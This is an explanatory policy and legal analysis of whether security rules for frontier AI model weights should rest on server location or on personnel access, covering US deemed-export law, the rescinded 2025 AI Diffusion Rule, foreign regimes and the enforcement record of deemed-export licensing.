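# Personnel access or server location as the basis for securing frontier model weights

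## Model weights and the two ways to draw a security boundary

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A model's architecture specifies a long series of mathematical operations, and the weights set how much each operation counts. Before training, the model's output is close to noise. Developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. The final weights are stored in a set of files, which takes up terabytes for the largest models.

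Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weight files secret. A file on a server sits in a building in some country, but people can also reach it over a network and may never go near the building. Rules to protect the weights can cover the building, the people, or both. US export officials have tried each of these since 2025.

### Why one stolen copy is enough

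The research organisation RAND (2024) grades the protection of weights on five levels, according to how capable an attacker each would stop. It explained that weights deserve special care because they contain the result of everything expensive about a model. Estimates at the time put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and a rival rebuilding such weights would also need the data, computing power and engineering. A thief needs only the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word).

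A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, turn it off or monitor how people use it. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can easily make more copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Published weights cannot be recalled either, so they fall outside the problem, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

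Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send questions through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company's servers run the model and return only the answer. RAND noted that most uses of a model inside the company don't require free read access to the full weights either, so developers can give staff an interface that resists copying. The size of the files also makes a bulk transfer easier to notice or block.

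This makes weights easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. The company can put them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the techniques behind the models, which are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

### Five kinds of access

People say "access to a model" for at least five different things.

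1. Holding a copy of the weights. The holder can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competing system, as an article in the online law journal Just Security points out. Nothing the developer does later changes this.
2. Administering the machines that store the weights. Administrators install software, fix faults and manage accounts. None of this requires looking at the weights. But someone with full control of a machine can usually read what is on it, unless the company has encrypted the files and keeps the keys elsewhere, or makes a second person approve sensitive actions.
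3. Using an internal model. Staff work with versions that the public has not seen, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes as typically more capable and less constrained than the released ones. An employee could draw sensitive technical information out of such a model, for example while testing how much help it gives with chemical weapons. The employee gets answers and no file.
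4. Querying a public model. The customer also gets only answers, with the safeguards on, through an account that the company can close. This is still worth something to an adversary, because some of those answers may contain information under export control.
5. Renting chips. The customer of a cloud data centre gets computing power and no model. With enough of it, the customer can train a model or run weights obtained somewhere else.

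The most important difference for security is what a person keeps after the company withdraws permission. A customer whose account is closed can no longer send queries but keeps the earlier answers, and one whose chip rental ends can no longer use the chips but keeps any model produced with them. Someone who has a copy of the weights keeps that copy whatever permission the company withdraws.

Administration is hard to classify because an administrator can work harmlessly for years and then take possession of the weights with one large transfer. Rented chips also matter, because a thief who has no data centre can use them to run stolen weights.

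### Export controls and the deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It decides which items need a licence, and for which destinations and recipients. Since October 2022 it has written the main US controls on advanced AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything inside the United States, items of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with US technology. Many items covered by the EAR don't need a licence. An export, in the basic sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", so sending a file abroad over the internet can count.

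The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is in the United States, so nothing has to cross a border. If a company shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents or naturalised citizens. Technology counts as released only if the foreign person actually obtains it, by inspecting it or through a spoken or written exchange. American firms have been subject to this rule for decades, so controlling people as well as places is an old idea.

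### Rules about places and rules about people

A location-based rule depends on the country or building where weights or chips are kept. The fullest defence of this approach for weights is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing rule that BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. BIS argued that focusing on "the physical locations of model weights" and large chip clusters would let people around the world keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs, on which the rule placed no new restrictions. Inspectors can also visit a building, which they cannot do with a user account.

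An access-based rule depends on which people, companies or accounts can reach the weights or chips, wherever these are. It can set stricter requirements for people with more sensitive access. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes light checks for most staff at AI companies, a deeper review for those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests, and the strictest review for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

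The US government applied a much blunter access-based rule in June 2026, when BIS told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described as novel the claim that providing access to a model is an export. A company can apply an access-based rule only as precisely as it can identify the person behind each account. Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide.

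Real rules often combine the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls who can reach advanced chips by requiring a licence for those bound for any data centre, wherever it is, that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Another part of the rule is mostly about where the chips go. It requires a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk there that they will end up elsewhere, but it includes an exemption for US-headquartered companies that depends on reporting.

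### A weak thesis and a strong one

The case for access-based rules has a strong form and a weak form, and the weak form is much easier to defend. It holds that governments and companies should regulate access as well as location, mainly because a person with the right permissions can copy a file from any distance. A rule that covers only the data centre's premises misses everyone who connects over the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted a version of this argument about chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states the aim of bringing protections on remote access further into line with existing controls on physical shipment.

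The main objection to even the weak thesis is that access-based rules burden employees and customers, nearly all of whom mean no harm. American AI companies also hire heavily from abroad, and *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which favours access controls, warns that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would push researchers towards competitors. This objection applies to crude access rules, and a rule covering only the handful of people who can move weights would avoid most of it.

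The strong thesis is that access should replace location as the basis for the security boundary. On this view, it is better to look directly at who holds the permissions and keys, because a server's location was only ever a rough proxy for who could access it, and it is a poor one now that so many administrators work remotely.

Some people can get at a server without an account, including the building's owner, the technicians who service the racks, and a government whose police enter with or without a warrant. BIS wrote in 2025 that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a validated operator in an allied country with robust export controls. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that physical contact is a form of access and that a well-written rule would count it. That may be right, but whoever applies the rule would then have to find out which country the building is in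 and how its government behaves, so the rule would still depend on location. The strong thesis therefore holds only if encryption and tamper-resistant hardware can make physical possession of the machine close to worthless.

### Virginia and the Gulf

Suppose a team of foreign administrators runs a server in Virginia from another country, while only a few vetted engineers can reach the weights on a second server, in a Gulf state that is not under a US arms embargo. This example has to assume that the government requires a licence to export these weights, because BIS has removed the export classification it created for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

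The Virginia server raises no issue under a purely location-based rule, since the weights have not left the country. Under an access-based rule, it is the first thing to examine, and the questions are who the administrators are, whether they can read the files, and whether they have standing access, meaning permission that is always on.

The definitions in the EAR fall somewhere between these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. If an administrator later uses a password to take the technology, the administrator has caused the release, not the company that put it on the server, unless the company conspired in the theft or is otherwise at fault. A company also needs authorisation to hand over a password when it knows that an unauthorised release will follow. So a company that gives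 foreign administrators broad permissions in good faith may well break no rule until one of them takes a copy. With weights that is very late, since the violation and the permanent loss happen at the same moment.

The Gulf server gets the opposite treatment, because under a location-based rule moving the weights there is an export and needs a licence, however few people can open them. The company may have a good reason for the move. BIS accepted in 2025 that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The EAR exempt unclassified technology under end-to-end encryption, provided that no third party gets the means of decryption and the owner does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. This exception suits an encrypted backup but suits a working model less well, because servers ordinarily have to decrypt weights to compute with them.

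An access-based rule might allow the Gulf server after a check of the engineers and their permissions. Whether it should depends on the threat from people other than those engineers. Suppose forty administrators in Virginia can each read the disk at any hour, while any copy in the Gulf needs approval from two people. The Gulf server is then probably safer against a dishonest employee. But the approvals would not stop the host government from seizing the machines, and the weights would then be only as safe as the hardware and encryption around them.

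## What export law says about weights, staff access and server location

US export law applies different tests to sending a file abroad, showing it to a foreign colleague and handing over a password. Most of the current wording dates from June 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its definitions, partly to clarify how they apply to data sent and stored electronically. The State Department published similar changes to its rules on weapons at the same time.

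These tests determine whether an export has happened and to which country. Whether that export needs a licence usually depends on the Commerce Control List, which gives sensitive items and the reasons for controlling each. Model weights had their own entry on the list from January 2025 to November 2026, though BIS never enforced it. The definitions are older than that entry and still apply, so it is easiest to start with them and assume for now that the weights need a licence.

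### Files, people and passports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include transmissions out of the United States, for which only the destination matters. An American engineer who downloads weights from a server in Virginia to a laptop in London has exported them to Britain, even if no foreigner sees them.

In a deemed export, the technology stays in the United States, so BIS determines the destination from the foreign person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Showing controlled technology in Texas to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada. Employers can apply this test easily because the answer is on a passport or residence card, but it is a weak measure of risk. Citizenship or residency is little guide to who might pay or threaten a person, and the test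 does not cover US citizens.

A deemed export can involve technology or source code "but not object code". Source code is what programmers write, and object code is what a machine runs. Weights, which are numbers produced by training, don't fit either description well. BIS has described AI models as software programs while classing their weights as technology. The label determines whether giving staff access can count as an export. If weights are technology, letting a Brazilian engineer in Texas open the file is an export to Brazil. If they are object code, it is not an export, and the law would apply only once somebody sent the file out of the country.

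### Passwords and encrypted copies

People who access weights remotely usually need a password or a digital key. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), anyone who causes a release needs authorisation for it, even if the release is "to yourself". BIS's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* (2016) restricts knowingly handing over a password. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. The password rule also covers object code, so when the recipient is abroad, it makes little difference whether weights are technology or software. BIS later extended the section to software keys, as its heading in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 734* shows.

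The exemption for end-to-end encrypted storage covers software as well as technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires encryption that meets a federal standard or is at least as effective, and the data has to stay encrypted between the sender's security boundary and the recipient's. The sender and the recipient can be the same company, so a developer can keep a backup in Dublin. If the developer gives the keys to the cloud company that runs the Dublin site, the exemption no longer applies. Technicians of any nationality who can reach only the encrypted file have not received the technology.

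The encryption rule is the closest the EAR come to a pure access test, since nearly everything in it depends on who has the key. Location still matters, because the owner may not deliberately store a copy in certain countries, including China and Russia. A government can seize an encrypted file and keep it until someone finds a way to open it.

### Remote use without a download

BIS had already addressed cloud computing in three advisory opinions, written replies to companies asking how the rules apply to them. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity over a network is a service, and that the supplier exports nothing unless it also sends the customer controlled software or technology. A customer who puts controlled data on the system and moves it abroad is the exporter of that data.

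In January 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud company does not need deemed-export licences for the foreign administrators who maintain its systems, because the company is not the exporter of the customers' data that they might come across. In November 2014 BIS advised that letting people abroad use software on a provider's servers is not an export of the software as long as they don't download it.

The 2014 reasoning fits AI models well. A customer in Nairobi who sends questions to a model in Virginia uses the weights without receiving them, so nobody has exported the weights to Kenya. The 2009 opinion gives much the same result for a customer who rents chips, although BIS has since approached that problem by licensing the chips themselves.

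The 2011 opinion matters most for remote administrators, but it protects only the cloud company. A developer that employs foreign administrators on its own servers is in a different position, because the weights are its own technology and it would be the exporter. Two administrators with the same nationality and the same permissions over the same file can therefore put their employers in different legal positions, depending on which employer owns the file. This distinction makes no sense as a protection against theft, since either administrator could take a copy.

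The 2016 definitions probably narrow the opinion further, because a cloud administrator who opens a customer's weights has caused a release, whatever the cloud company's position. Advisory opinions are also a weak basis for an industry's practice, because BIS wrote them about particular facts, years before frontier models existed, and can depart from them more easily than from a regulation.

### When the answer is the export

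The advisory opinions are about software that stays on the server. But the model's answer leaves the server, and one can reasonably argue that an answer can itself be controlled technology.

The argument starts from the EAR's definition of technology, which covers information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, among other things, whether a person or a machine composed it. A written exchange with a foreign person can release technology, in the United States or abroad. Suppose a company's model gives a user in Brazil unpublished details needed to build a controlled chip-making machine. If one of the company's engineers had emailed the same text, the company would have exported technology to Brazil. It's hard to see why the result should change because a model wrote it.

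The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published information, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's description of their scope, so much of what models produce would not be controlled. An answer that only repeats textbooks and open websites, for example, is not an export of controlled technology. But a capable model might combine public facts into a working design that nobody has published, and companies also give models confidential documents to work with. The exclusion for published information would not cover either case.

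The argument is weaker when officials apply it to the model as a whole rather than to a particular answer. BIS has held since 2016 that potential access is not a release. On that view, a model that could produce controlled technology has released nothing until it does so. This would justify requiring a licence for particular answers, or filters that block them, but hardly a licence for all use of the model. A defender of broader control could reply that nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose model will disclose, and that if the filters are unreliable, the only option left is to restrict who can use the model. That reply depends mostly on how good the filters are, a technical question that can't be resolved from the definitions. BIS nevertheless took the broader view in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. Requiring a licence before a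 company may send someone an answer also raises a First Amendment question about prior restraint, which courts would have to settle.

### The 2025 control on weights

BIS first controlled model weights specifically in January 2025, through a worldwide licensing rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added ECCN 4E091 to the control list (4 for computers, E for technology). This entry covered the closed, or unpublished, weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations.

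The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the count of training operations includes initial training and later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. For a simple layer with N weights, each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on D pieces takes about 6ND operations. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

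A developer might have tried to stay under the compute threshold by using a large model to write the training data for a smaller one. BIS partly prevented this. If more than a tenth of the smaller model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the data-writing model's weights were unpublished, the operations spent training that model.

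BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for capability and promised to look at better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. US government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because a later model could fall below the threshold and still be more capable than an older one above it.

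The control did not cover published weights. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than a threshold, which BIS defined as the number needed to train a model that matched the best published model on widely used benchmarks. These models needed no licence because a thief had no reason to steal something worse than what was available free. Models built from published weights were exempt too, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of that threshold, whichever was higher.

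So each stronger open model would have raised the threshold. BIS added that it should not fall as training methods became more efficient, which gave developers some certainty. A developer could rely on guidance from BIS, an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or a formal ruling it requested. The exclusion makes sense for general ability. Because the comparison used an aggregate score, the exclusion works less well for a closed model that is mediocre on most benchmarks but unusually good at, say, designing pathogens.

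Weights above the threshold needed a licence for every destination. BIS expected to refuse applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they had trained the model with certain advanced chips subject to the EAR. A model trained in Singapore on such chips could therefore need a US licence even if no American had worked on it.

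### Headquarters instead of place or person

The rule's detailed provisions depended at least as much on where a company had its headquarters as on where the weights were kept, although BIS had presented the rule as a control on storage location. An exception from the licence requirement allowed exports of weights to any company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in one of the 19 listed places. The company could receive them anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, provided the storage site met security conditions.

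In the earlier example of the Gulf server, an American developer could have sent its weights to its own data centre in a Gulf state without a licence, as long as the site met the conditions. A local company with an equally secure building next door would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one. Either way, the weights would have been in the same city, under the same government and perhaps in the care of the same contractors. BIS was evidently relying on the influence that the US and allied governments have over companies based in their territory. That influence helps when something goes wrong, but it doesn't protect the building from the host state.

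The rule's treatment of staff also depended on where their employer was headquartered. BIS exempted the "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the listed places from the deemed-export licence for weights. It extended this exemption to deemed reexports, in which someone outside the United States releases controlled technology to a national of a third country. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer could therefore have worked with the weights in California without a licence under the new entry. The drafters must have known that much of the industry's workforce comes from abroad. Because of the exemption, the licence requirement gave almost no protection against a dishonest permanent employee.

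The Bureau of Industry and Security defines permanent employees fairly broadly. The definition includes people whom a company employs for at least a year, and some long-term contractors who work at the company's facilities or at places it assigns. A foreign consultant on a three-month contract would not have qualified. But the exemption applied only to releases to people, so it didn't cover sending a file across a border. If a permanent employee had downloaded the weights to a laptop in Nairobi, that would have been an ordinary export, and the laptop would not have met the storage conditions.

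The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar position on remote staff when a company asked in December 2024 about an employee working remotely in Russia who needed to download encryption software. BIS replied that a licence exception was available for permanent and regular employees of companies based in the United States or certain partner countries. The exception did not cover independent contractors in Russia who worked directly for a US-based company, so sending them the software required a licence. Both groups would download the software to the same country, so the difference must come from the employer's control over its staff. An employer's ability to train and discipline employees gives some protection, but less in Russia than BIS's distinction implies.

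### Conditions on buildings, interfaces and staff

Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the rule, at the end of a supplement about data centres, set out how the recipient had to store the weights if the exporter used the exception. They show that BIS did not think location was enough to keep the weights secure.

Paragraph 14 set out the general requirements. A data centre had to meet a demanding federal security standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server room could have no windows. The operator needed mechanisms to detect tampering, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. BIS also required procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Such procedures are sensible protection against burglars, but a company can do little to stop a host government that sends soldiers to take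 the chips.

Paragraph 15 required the operator to keep the weights on dedicated machines that no other organisation used. For every interface that led to the weights, directly or indirectly, the operator had to work out how much data legitimate use required, monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the cap would still have let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict the interface to a narrow API, for purposes such as answering queries or fine-tuning. Extracting a two-terabyte file in six months requires about 130 kilobytes per second, which is slow for any office network. The API restriction would therefore have applied to an administrator's ordinary remote connection unless the operator had throttled it severely.

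These limits applied to connections regardless of who was using them or where that person was. They are access-based rules in the strict sense. Unlike anything in the deemed-export rules, they would have worked against an American citizen in the next room as well as a foreign contractor on another continent.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to plan a vetting system for everyone with access to the data centre or its "corresponding systems", a phrase broad enough to include remote administrators. The specific criteria, however, applied to people with unescorted access to the data centre. BIS wanted operators to screen these people against US sanctions lists. Operators also had to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or for a company on a US blacklist. People who had worked for other companies based in those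 countries needed further checks on their continuing ties.

The checks were based on past employers rather than nationality. A Chinese citizen who had studied and worked only in the United States could pass, while an American who had once worked for a blacklisted Chinese firm could not. This approach is better targeted than the nationality test for deemed exports because it depends on a concrete tie, but it can miss people who hide their ties to a foreign intelligence service in order to steal weights. Perhaps for this reason, BIS also required a full insider-threat programme, following guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, to detect and manage risks among people who had already passed the checks.

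The rule's greater omission was in domestic security. BIS attached these conditions, including windowless rooms, to copies that went abroad under the exception and to companies that sought a special status for importing large numbers of chips. A developer that kept its weights in Virginia had to meet none of them under this rule, even if its access permissions were careless or contractors in several countries administered the machines. The employee exemption widened this gap.

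Nobody knows how well the conditions would have worked, because BIS abandoned enforcement well before the January 2026 deadline for complying with these three paragraphs.

### What controls closed weights now

In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the main provisions, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement came amid protests from industry and US partners and allies, and it left companies unsure which parts were still valid. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. It kept the worldwide reach of a provision on foreign-made advanced chips and, in the same document, introduced new controls on chips for remote customers.

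Closed weights therefore have no entry of their own on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security classifies items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list as EAR99, a residual category that covers most ordinary commercial goods. The weights of the most capable American models are now EAR99 unless another entry covers a particular model. An EAR99 item generally needs no export licence unless it is going to an embargoed destination, to a person or company on a US blacklist, or for a prohibited purpose such as weapons of mass destruction. A US developer could ordinarily send unencrypted weights to its office in Nairobi without an export licence.

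The removal also reopened the question of whether weights are technology or software. While 4E091 existed, BIS classified them as technology, so showing them to a foreign employee could be a deemed export. A company could now argue that weights are machine-readable software, which the deemed export rule does not cover. The distinction currently has little practical effect, because most deemed exports of EAR99 items need no licence. It would matter again if BIS imposed a new control on weights without specifying which category they belong to.

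BIS can act quickly. It can list an item temporarily, under a special series of codes, while it decides on a permanent classification. It can also use an is-informed letter to tell a single company that specified exports need a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Such a letter can cover weights, access or both, even if they aren't listed. A model built specifically for weapons might instead fall under the State Department's stricter arms rules.

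General export law currently restricts neither where most closed weights are kept nor access to them by most foreign staff. The government can still intervene case by case, by letter. This is flexible, but it makes it hard for a developer to plan its data centres or hiring, because it can't know whether it will receive a letter.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has no general deemed-export rule. Under its dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, and also making it available electronically to people there. Whether remote access is an export therefore depends on where the person is. A Brazilian engineer in Munich can open a controlled file at work without an export taking place. If the same engineer opens it from São Paulo, the company has exported it to Brazil, even though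 the server is still in Germany.

The regulation has a narrow exception for people inside the EU. A company may need authorisation to give technical assistance to a resident of a third country who is temporarily in the EU, if the assistance relates to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The American rule is much broader and can apply to an engineer with a work visa and no connection to weapons.

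British law developed from an earlier EU regulation and is similar in this respect. It controls transfers of technology to people abroad, but covers transfers within the country mainly when they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction overseas. Under official guidance on cloud storage, the locations of the sender and intended recipient matter much more than the location of the server. Britain addresses part of the remaining risk through immigration rules, which require many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain clearance before they get a visa.

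The European and British approach has a clear advantage for remote work. It treats anyone who logs in from abroad as abroad, whatever their nationality, which fits the fact that people in another country are hard to question or arrest. But it does not cover a foreign agent who takes a job in Munich or London. The American test covers that person, though only if the technology is on the control list and the employer has no exemption.

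China's law is closer to the American one and in some ways broader. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers both the transfer of controlled items out of the country and their provision by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign organisations and individuals. The item need not cross a border in the second case, so a Chinese engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Shanghai could need a licence. The law's wording also covers Chinese citizens who work abroad, whereas the American deemed-export rule depends on the recipient's nationality. A Chinese researcher at a foreign AI company could in principle have duties under both systems.

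## The record of deemed-export licences and penalties

The deemed-export rule is the closest thing the United States has to a long trial of an access-based control. Since 1994, American employers have needed a licence to share certain technology with certain foreign employees. The government has published some figures on licence applications and refusals, and it announces penalties. The record is patchy for a rule this old, but it gives some idea of what happens when a government protects technology by regulating who may see it.

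### Where the rule came from

Before 1994, a disclosure inside the United States counted as an export mainly if the person making it knew or intended that the technology would leave the country. To enforce this, officials had to show that knowledge or intent. The Commerce Department removed the condition in 1994, so the disclosure itself counted as an export regardless of what the recipient did next.

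Whether the employer needs a licence depends on the employee's home country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's report for fiscal year 2002. For example, an employer may need a licence to show a chip design to a Chinese engineer but not to a German one.

### Getting a licence

An employer normally files a separate deemed-export licence application for each named person. It describes the technology, the job, and the person's education, work history and immigration status, and explains how it will keep the person away from other controlled technology. If the person later moves to a project with different controlled technology, the employer may have to apply again. This process suits an aircraft factory better than an AI company, where people often change projects.

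The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as GAO, Congress's audit office, described in 2025. Disagreements go to an interagency committee. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counted 614 such cases among nearly 38,000 applications for exports of all kinds, and 45 of them went on to a panel of assistant secretaries.

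Approval usually comes with conditions. BIS may, for example, limit the person to the technology in the application or require the employer to follow a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access what. The conditions probably matter more than the licence itself because they affect what the person can do every day, but they work only if the employer follows them.

The published waiting times mix deemed exports with ordinary ones. The average for all applications was 38 days in fiscal year 2023. It had risen to 62 days by calendar year 2025, partly because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Applications involving China take longer. *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's account of official testimony,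 gives an average of about 90 days for China in 2022 and 43 days for everywhere else.

In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35% of companies cited delays in deemed-export licences. The council represents American companies that do business with China, so its members are more affected by these delays than most companies and have an incentive to report them. Still, an employee who waits three months for permission may miss most of a project.

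### How many licences, and for whom

As of April 2024, the newest deemed-export statistics listed on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website covered 2018 to 2022. The 2025 annual report has no separate figure for deemed exports. The best yearly series is in the bureau's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022*, which gives licence applications for Indian nationals alongside the worldwide total.

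| Year | Applications, all nationalities | Applications, Indian nationals | Approved | Returned without action | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 969 | 93 | 79 | 14 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,308 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1,207 | 103 | 92 | 11 | 0 |
| 2021 | 924 | 116 | 99 | 17 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1,457 | 112 | 102 | 9 | 1 |

The last three columns cover only Indian nationals. The worldwide total averaged just under 1,200 a year, and in 2022 it was less than 4% of all applications BIS reviewed.

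BIS denied one application for an Indian national in five years. Its approval rate in 2022 was only 91% because BIS counts applications it returned without a decision, such as those that were incomplete or where the employer didn't need a licence. Excluding those, BIS approved 102 of 103.

*BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that returned applications distort approval rates for ordinary exports to China in the same way. It also noted that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. This effect is probably large for deemed exports, because an employer who expects trouble getting a licence can give the job to somebody else without the decision appearing in any statistics.

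Chinese nationals account for a large share of deemed-export licences. BIS denied three (0.6%) of 482 licences for release to Chinese nationals in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). The 482 would be about 40% of worldwide applications that year. In fiscal year 2002, deemed exports already made up 40% of the 777 licences that BIS approved for China, or roughly 310.

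Denials were just as rare in fiscal year 2001, when the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected three, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors. Most of the approvals allowed people from what the auditors called "countries of concern" to work with advanced computers, electronics, or telecommunications and information security.

Licensing officials can attach conditions and ask for changes, and the need to apply may discourage the worst cases. But officials hardly ever bar a company from employing a particular person on a particular technology, so licensing is a weak way to screen people.

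Deemed-export licensing also reaches few people. In fiscal year 2022, immigration officials approved more than 400,000 petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, or roughly 300 for every deemed-export application. The gap does not measure evasion, because most of those workers never see controlled technology and many come from countries whose nationals rarely need a licence. Since 2011, employers have had to certify on the visa form whether the worker will need a deemed-export licence. This makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about the rule, though the company still answers the question itself.

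### The exclusion for advanced chips

BIS left some deemed exports out of its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* explains that American companies do not need a licence to release certain related technology and source code to Chinese nationals in the United States. They would need one to send the same technology to China.

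The firm was summarising an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024), which found that licensing officers had adequately prevented improper approvals of controlled items for China. The auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for China over five years and found none that broke the regulations. If the sample was random, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, an audit of approved applications can't detect releases made without an application, whether or not BIS required one.

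The deemed-export record is a poor guide to AI because BIS exempted part of the technology closest to frontier models from the rule, then did much the same for permanent employees when it wrote the 2025 control on weights. Both decisions make sense if the industry can't manage without its foreign engineers, but they leave no series of licences or penalties from which to judge how the rule would work for the people who build these systems.

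### Companies that showed technology to their own staff

BIS's settlement announcements describe cases in which companies received small penalties for letting foreign employees see controlled technology at work.

Ingersoll Machine Tools, an Illinois manufacturer, paid $126,000 in the mid-2000s after Indian and Italian nationals received technology for advanced machine tools, including five-axis milling machines. The company had reported itself. The chipmaker Maxim Integrated Products paid $192,000 in 2008 to settle allegations that included releasing technology for electronic components to Chinese and Iranian nationals on its staff.

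Intevac, a California equipment maker, paid $115,000 in a 2014 settlement after a Russian employee received drawings and other development and production technology without a licence. Its legal department had identified the problem and the company had applied for a licence, but it failed to stop further releases while BIS considered the application. That failure makes this the most instructive of the settlements for a company with weights to protect.

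Microwave Engineering Corporation in Massachusetts paid $100,000 in 2016 for releasing controlled technology to a Chinese national whom it employed.

Together these four companies paid $533,000. By comparison, BIS fined the chip-design software company Cadence $95 million in 2025, mainly for supplying hardware, software and design technology to a Chinese military university under an alias. The gap is partly due to how the law sets the maximum penalty for each violation, which is a fixed sum (about $375,000 in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Showing an engineer a drawing on a screen doesn't generate an invoice as a shipment does, so the fixed sum usually sets the limit. Model weights could be worth far more if officials valued them by what they cost to train, but nobody has tested this.

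### Prosecutions

Criminal cases are rarer and involve worse conduct. The best known is that of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, whom prosecutors charged under the separate law on arms exports. Roth was working on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to its technical data and took project material to China on a laptop. The university's export-control officer had warned him about the restrictions. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

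Prosecutors had to prove that the students had access to the data and that Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that either student passed anything to a foreign government. The sentence can seem harsh for that reason, but it can also seem fair because Roth ignored a direct warning about military data.

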